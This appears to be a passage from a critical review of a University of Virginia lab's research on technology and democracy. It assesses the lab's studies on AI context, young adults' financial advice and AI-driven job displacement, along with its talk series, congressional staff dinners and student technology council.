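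These are believable accounts of how people work around a tool's faults, but they do not show that collecting more data fails. One interview suggests that it can help. A physician had pasted hundreds of pages of their own writing into ChatGPT's memory, then asked it to answer some interview questions for a university department. The physician said the answers "sounded exactly like me" and needed few changes.

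The researchers also labelled 28 mentions of a result that suited the participant's context and only 10 of an interaction that caused trouble. These counts partly depend on what the interviewers asked, so they are not success rates, but they fit poorly with a paper about failure. The subtitle refers to "barriers to adoption", but the researchers deliberately chose people who use AI often, so the sample excluded anyone whom the barriers had stopped.

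Moss and colleagues also make a technical argument, citing research in which models given very long inputs missed information in the middle. This argument will date fastest, since it depends on the models tested. The social argument should last longer, because even a model that reads everything perfectly may not identify which of two clients an accountant means. The paper suggests that tools should work out the context with the user instead of accumulating data. To show that this helps, someone would have to build such a tool and compare the results.

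The evidence on young adults' finances is harder to judge. *Financial Lives in the Networked Generation*, the FLiNG report, came out in spring 2026. Lana Swartz, who teaches media studies at UVA, told WTOP (*The troubling place young adults often go for financial advice, and why*, 2026) that social media is now young people's main source of financial advice, ahead of their parents. The report also warns that investment apps designed like games encourage quick, risky decisions. Swartz also said that people in their 20s to 40s are at least as likely as older people to fall for scams.

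The lab's part in this research is unclear. Snyder interviewed Maximilian Brichta about it for *Young Adults Rely on Social Media for Financial Advice*. The University of Virginia's *Is Gen Z falling behind financially?* lists Brichta as a fellow at a different UVA centre, Thriving Youth in a Digital Environment. That centre appears to be the lab's sister initiative on young people.

MediaPost's *Young Adults Follow Social Influencers Instead Of Mainstream Financial Institutions* (2026) quotes the authors as calling the change "a categorical transformation", but neither it nor WTOP gives the sample or the method. The figures that circulate with the story come from other sources. Brichta's *How personal finance advice is getting political, thanks to ‘finfluencers’* cites a 2025 Gallup poll in which 42% of people aged 18 to 29 said they sought financial advice on social media. That is less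 than half, so social media can hardly be the main source of financial advice for most people of that age.

### Projects without results yet

An urban digital twin is a computer simulation of a city that officials can use to try out a policy before they adopt it. For example, they could close a simulated street and see where the traffic goes. According to the DTD Lab's *Urban Digital Twins and Democracy* page, such models can erode privacy, reproduce biases in the data and favour efficiency over democratic values. The lab leads UVA's collaboration with Bologna, Italy, on a digital twin that puts ethics first. The page lists Andrew Mondschein, Reia, Nicole West Bassoff and Laurent Dubois, in that order, but does not name a project leader.

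The project's only listed output so far is a talk from October 2026. *Towards Civic Digital Twins* (Luca, Lepri and colleagues, 2024) presents Bologna's model as a more citizen-centred kind of digital twin, but it was written by the people building the model, who work for an Italian research foundation, the city and a local urban innovation foundation. The lab could usefully study whether residents of Bologna can challenge the simulation's predictions, and whether officials ever change a plan when they do.

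The lab does pay for the three projects that won its AI & Democracy grants for 2026-27. None has reported results.

David Leblang, a political scientist at UVA, models the idea of an "AI Shock" on the "China Shock", the name for research on how competition from Chinese imports eliminated jobs in American factory towns and increased populism. The DTD Lab's *The AI Shock and American Democracy* page argues that AI could be a bigger and different shock, hitting professionals in coastal cities while rural areas get the data centres but few of the profits.

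Leblang plans to study three things:

1. whether people who lose their jobs and move keep their political views
2. how rural communities with data centres see their place in the AI economy
3. how migration caused by AI will change the distribution of political power after the 2030 census

The third question depends on AI displacing many people, and on enough of them moving to another state by 2030 to change how many House seats each state gets after the census. Leblang will also have to distinguish them from people who leave expensive cities for other reasons. The second question is the easiest to answer soon, because the data centres are already in place and the Pennsylvania fieldwork provides a comparison.

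**Open-Source AI as Democratic Infrastructure.** Alexander Gates, Tom Hartvigsen, Hannah Cyberey and Steven L. Johnson, a co-lead, will study AI models and software that anyone can download and adapt. According to the DTD Lab, they plan a framework to measure who participates in open-source AI, who has influence over it and who gains the value it creates. Thousands of volunteers might improve a model, for example, while one company decides what goes into the next version and another earns money from it. Participation should be the easiest to measure because contributions to open software usually leave a public record. Profits often do not, and the lab's short description does not say where the team will get data on them.

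**AI Impact Atlas.** Anil Kumar Vullikanti, Kemi Jona and Madhav Marathe plan easy-to-use tools that show business leaders, policymakers and the public how AI affects the workforce. It is unclear from the description whether the Atlas will record past job changes or predict future ones. Leblang could use a record for some of the displacement data that AI Shock needs. Predictions would be harder to trust at first, and the team would have to publish them with dates so others could check them against later employment figures.

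## Public talks, workshops and the student council

The DTD Lab has scheduled about 50 events since November 2023, most of them online and open to anyone. More than half belong to two series, Gender & Tech, which Reia organised with the postdoctoral fellow Yasmin Curzi, and Co-Opting AI, which Mona Sloane convenes. Such events can show which problems researchers, campaigners and residents think deserve attention, but finding out how common a problem is or whether a policy has reduced it takes counting and comparison, which the lab's studies attempt.

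### Gender & Tech

The series covered how digital technology affects women, queer people and gender-diverse people, and how to govern it with their rights in mind. Each session had two speakers and included international perspectives, according to the DTD Lab's *Gender & Tech Online Talk Series* page. Reia and Curzi planned one 75-minute session a month and held ten in just over a year. The dates below are from the DTD Lab's *Yasmin Curzi* page.

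| Date | Topic |
|---|---|
| April 25, 2025 | Digital Colonialism |
| May 27, 2025 | Data Governance |
| August 28, 2025 | Platform Governance |
| September 29, 2025 | Technocapitalism & Environmental Justice |
| October 29, 2025 | Data Work & Political Participation |
| December 2, 2025 | Trans-inclusive Technology Governance |
| January 27, 2026 | Dis/Misinformation & Political Extremism |
| February 24, 2026 | Digital Transformation |
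| March 26, 2026 | Immigration & Techno-authoritarianism |
| May 5, 2026 | Possible AI Futures |

Reia and Curzi chose the subjects and wrote the announcements, so the questions in the announcements are theirs and are not evidence of what the speakers concluded.

**Data Governance.** The speakers were Anita Gurumurthy of IT for Change, an Indian research and advocacy group, and Chenai Chair of My Data Rights – Africa. In *Gender & Tech Online Talk Series*, Reia and Curzi (2025) asked for a "global majority perspective", roughly the view from outside the rich Western countries. They also asked which policies would let women, gender-diverse people and other marginalised groups regain control over their digital footprints and identities.

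The session also covered privacy and digital sovereignty, which means a country's or community's control over its own data and systems. The two can conflict when a government requires companies to store its citizens' data inside the country. The country gains sovereignty, but a gay man may have more to fear from his own government than from a foreign company.

**Data Work and Political Participation.** Platforms and AI systems depend on people who label data and moderate posts, often for low pay and out of sight. The speakers on this subject were Milagros Miceli of the DAIR research institute and Tatiana Dias of the news outlet The Intercept Brasil. In *Gender & Tech Talk Series*, Reia and Curzi (2025) hoped the two would discuss how the digital economy reproduces old divisions between men's and women's work, and what could protect the workers.

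One question the DTD Lab (2025) published for the session was in what ways women, queer and gender-diverse workers are "disproportionately concentrated" in insecure and undervalued jobs. This presupposes that they are, which may well be true but would take a survey of the workforce to establish. An interview with a content moderator can reveal what the job does to a person, which a survey might miss. Despite the session's title, none of the published questions was about political participation.

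**Possible AI Futures.** Cynthia Khoo, a senior fellow at the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, spoke at the closing session. According to the Citizen Lab's *Gender and Tech* (2026), Khoo discussed consent and refusal when others develop AI, deploy it and impose it on the people it is most likely to harm. Refusal is also a theme of Reia's work on nightlife, but party organisers can refuse more easily than job applicants, who usually cannot opt out of the software that sorts their applications.

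The sixth session was the closest to Reia's own research. One question the DTD Lab set for it was how technology can make gender-diverse communities more visible while protecting their human rights. Reia faced the same problem when describing Montreal's informal nightlife.

In 2021 Siva Vaidhyanathan worried that the Karsh Institute would become a forum too timid to say anything. Gender & Tech has the opposite problem, because titles like "Digital Colonialism" and "Techno-authoritarianism" imply a verdict before the discussion starts, and the known speakers mostly come from groups that criticise technology companies. The main exception is Madeleine Redfern of CanArctic Inuit Networks, a company that aims to bring fibre-optic internet to the Canadian Arctic. Reia and Curzi (2026), in *Gender & Tech Talk Series*, paired Redfern with Jamila Venturini of the Latin American digital rights group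 Derechos Digitales to discuss conflicts between public goods and private interests. This pairing was more likely to produce disagreement than the other three because Redfern's company has to build and pay for a network.

None of the seven speakers at these four sessions represented a large platform or a regulator. People who share a starting point can disagree about remedies, such as whether to regulate or ban a system, but they are less likely to question whether the harm is as large as the organisers think.

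In 2025 the lab promised that all the discussions would become an open access report. The series page has ten recordings but no report. The report would be worth finishing, because critics can check a written claim much more easily than a remark 50 minutes into a video. The lab has published written work from other events. Its website has a collection of essays on AI, environmental justice and creativity, the subjects of two events in October 2024, and a paper of insights from a meeting on AI-generated visual propaganda.

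### Co-Opting AI

Each session in Sloane's series covers one subject, usually online for 75 minutes on a weekday afternoon. The lab scheduled 20 sessions between November 2023 and November 2026. The subjects included obvious ones for a lab that studies democracy, such as campaigning, crime and privacy, but also athletics, anatomy, antiquity, cars, museums, debt and taxes. The most recent sessions were on archives, quantum technology and film. Sloane also edits a book series of the same name at the University of California Press.

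Insurance, the subject on March 25, 2026, shows why a narrow topic can be useful. Insurers have always set prices by predicting risk. If AI predicts each customer's risk more accurately, careful drivers may pay less, while people with a genetic illness may pay more or be unable to get cover at all. A general talk on bias in AI could easily miss this harm because it comes from an accurate prediction.

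The titles are also more neutral than those of Gender & Tech. An accountant who thinks AI will make tax returns easier could speak at a session called "Taxes" without having to reject its premise. The drawback of the variety is that each subject gets only one session, so later panels don't have to respond to claims made in earlier ones.

### Dinners for congressional staff

For the Technology and Democracy Exchange, the lab has organised three dinners with panel discussions instead of the planned working sessions of half a day to two weeks. According to its *Technology & Democracy Exchange* page, the lab's partner was the Kluge Center at the Library of Congress in Washington, and all the invited guests were congressional staffers, who help members of Congress write laws. Aynne Kokas put the panels together, and Reia and Sloane were among the speakers.

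The first evening covered the questions and people that technology policy has left out, and access problems such as poor rural broadband. At the second, the panel argued that US policymakers need to consider new regulation in Brazil, India and China. The third covered technologies that Congress will have to legislate on, including AI and cryptocurrency. In all, 174 people attended, including Democratic and Republican staff from both the House and the Senate.

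Getting that many staffers from both parties to listen is an achievement. But the event lasted only an evening, less than the shortest format in the plan, and the audience did not work on a problem with the speakers. The panels included "practitioners", though it is unclear whether any came from technology companies. The lab says its members made contacts with staffers who had particular interests, but it does not name a bill, hearing or memo that resulted.

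The lab also counts many of its public webinars as contributions to the Exchange. It held two all-day meetings on social contagion, AI and democracy at UVA's commerce school, in April 2025 and January 2026. These were closer to the planned length, but the lab does not list them under the Exchange.

### Single events

On October 21, 2025, the technology journalist Karen Hao spoke at UVA about her book *Empire of AI*. The book compares AI companies, above all OpenAI, with colonial empires because they take other people's data and labour and justify it as progress for humanity. Sloane moderated, and the lab was one of three sponsors. The DTD Lab later shared a headline that described Hao as presenting "two paths society can take", so she evidently does not think such empires are inevitable.

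In April 2026 the lab held an online event called "The AI Con", also the title of a book by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna. Hao thinks AI companies have gained too much power, while Bender and Hanna argue that much of what they promise is hype. The argument about hype has become harder to make as AI has improved. Both books are hostile to the industry, and the lab has not announced a similar event with someone who builds AI systems and would defend them.

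The discussion "What AI Means for Work and Democracy" was scheduled for November 16, 2026, at UVA's Miller Center. The DTD Lab lists it under David Leblang's AI Shock project. The project has no results yet, so speakers could explain its argument but not establish whether it is correct.

Other events covered predictive policing, digital media in Iran's uprising and grassroots democracy in western Pennsylvania. In 2026 the lab also posted three talks on Brazil's election: one on the situation before the vote, one between the first round and the runoff, and one afterwards. This format lets viewers compare what the speakers expected with what happened. A new series, Taking Tech Back, is due to begin on December 15 with a session on AI infrastructure.

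The lab and UVA's Center for Community Partnerships also ran a writing contest on "Democracy in a Digital World" for local students in grades 6 to 12. It drew 141 entries in 2025. The entries might show what teenagers in Charlottesville worry about, although students who enter a writing contest are unlikely to be typical.

### The Student Technology Council

The Student Technology Council is the lab's most direct attempt to give the public a say in decisions about technology. Sloane's research group, the Sloane Lab, leads the project. The DTD Lab and three other funders support it with money and administration.

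When students returned in autumn 2025, UVA's dining service had replaced GrubHub with WahooEats, a food-ordering app that had broken features and did not link to their university cards. In *U.Va. needs student self-governance on technology issues*, Calhoun and Kitzmann (2025), two student researchers in the Sloane Lab, argued that the university could have avoided these problems by involving students in buying and developing the app.

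The story does not entirely support their conclusion. Students complained online, and on September 9 the dining service announced that GrubHub would return, so the complaints worked quickly without a council. A council might still have helped by raising the problems before the launch.

*The Student Technology Council aims for student technology self-governance* (2026), an article in UVA's student newspaper, The Cavalier Daily, describes a plan for an elected council with 12 representatives: two from each of the four undergraduate years, two graduate students and two students from the professional schools. The Student Council and the Honor Committee, which students run to deal with lying, cheating and stealing, would each have an additional seat. This was the plan in April, when Sloane told the newspaper that the technology council "doesn't exist yet".

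The Cavalier Daily's *Student Technology Council aims to represent students on technological issues* (2026) reports that by September the council had 20 members and that Kayla Kim, a fourth-year data science student, was its first chair. It is unclear how the members were chosen. None of their biographies on the DTD Lab's *Student Technology Council* page mentions an election to the council, and one calls the group a pilot. All the biographies are of undergraduates, so the four seats for graduate and professional students seem to be empty still.

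The members of the lab's student council seem to have a wider range of views on AI than the speakers at its talks. One has been an ambassador for the AI company Anthropic, another audits image generators for bias, and a third wants to protect artists' rights from AI. Several already hold posts in student government, including Kim, who represents the data science school on both the Student Council and the Honor Committee. Those posts should help the lab's council get its views heard, but they also mean that some members already had a way to make their views heard.

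The council's role is to advise the university's decision-makers on how students see the buying, development and governance of technology. Under the April plan, the representatives would also write the council's bylaws, draft memos on local, state and federal policy, and work with administrators. These duties would give them no power to decide anything except the bylaws, so supporters' description of the council as a "legislative body" is misleading.

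The organisers have considered two ways to give the council more authority. In spring, they wanted UVA to recognise it as a *special status organization*, which carries out certain duties on the university's behalf. This would need approval from a senior university authority. Wetmore (2026), in *The case for the Student Technology Council*, supported the idea because it would bring official mentorship, delegated authority and funding. Wetmore would also like faculty and administrators to join the discussions, and points to a committee at the University of California, Berkeley, where faculty, staff and students assess the risks of proposed AI tools. That committee is also advisory, but its job is clearer because it reviews specific tools rather than representing student opinion.

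In September, Kim hoped to make the council a branch of the Student Council. It is unclear whether this would replace the bid for special status. A branch would have a firmer place in student government, but students would still need the administration to show them a contract before signing it.

Neither the lab nor the newspaper reports that the council has influenced any decision, which is unsurprising because its members held their first autumn retreat only in September. UVA's next purchase of software for students would be a fair test of the council's influence, provided the council publishes its advice and the university explains how it responded.
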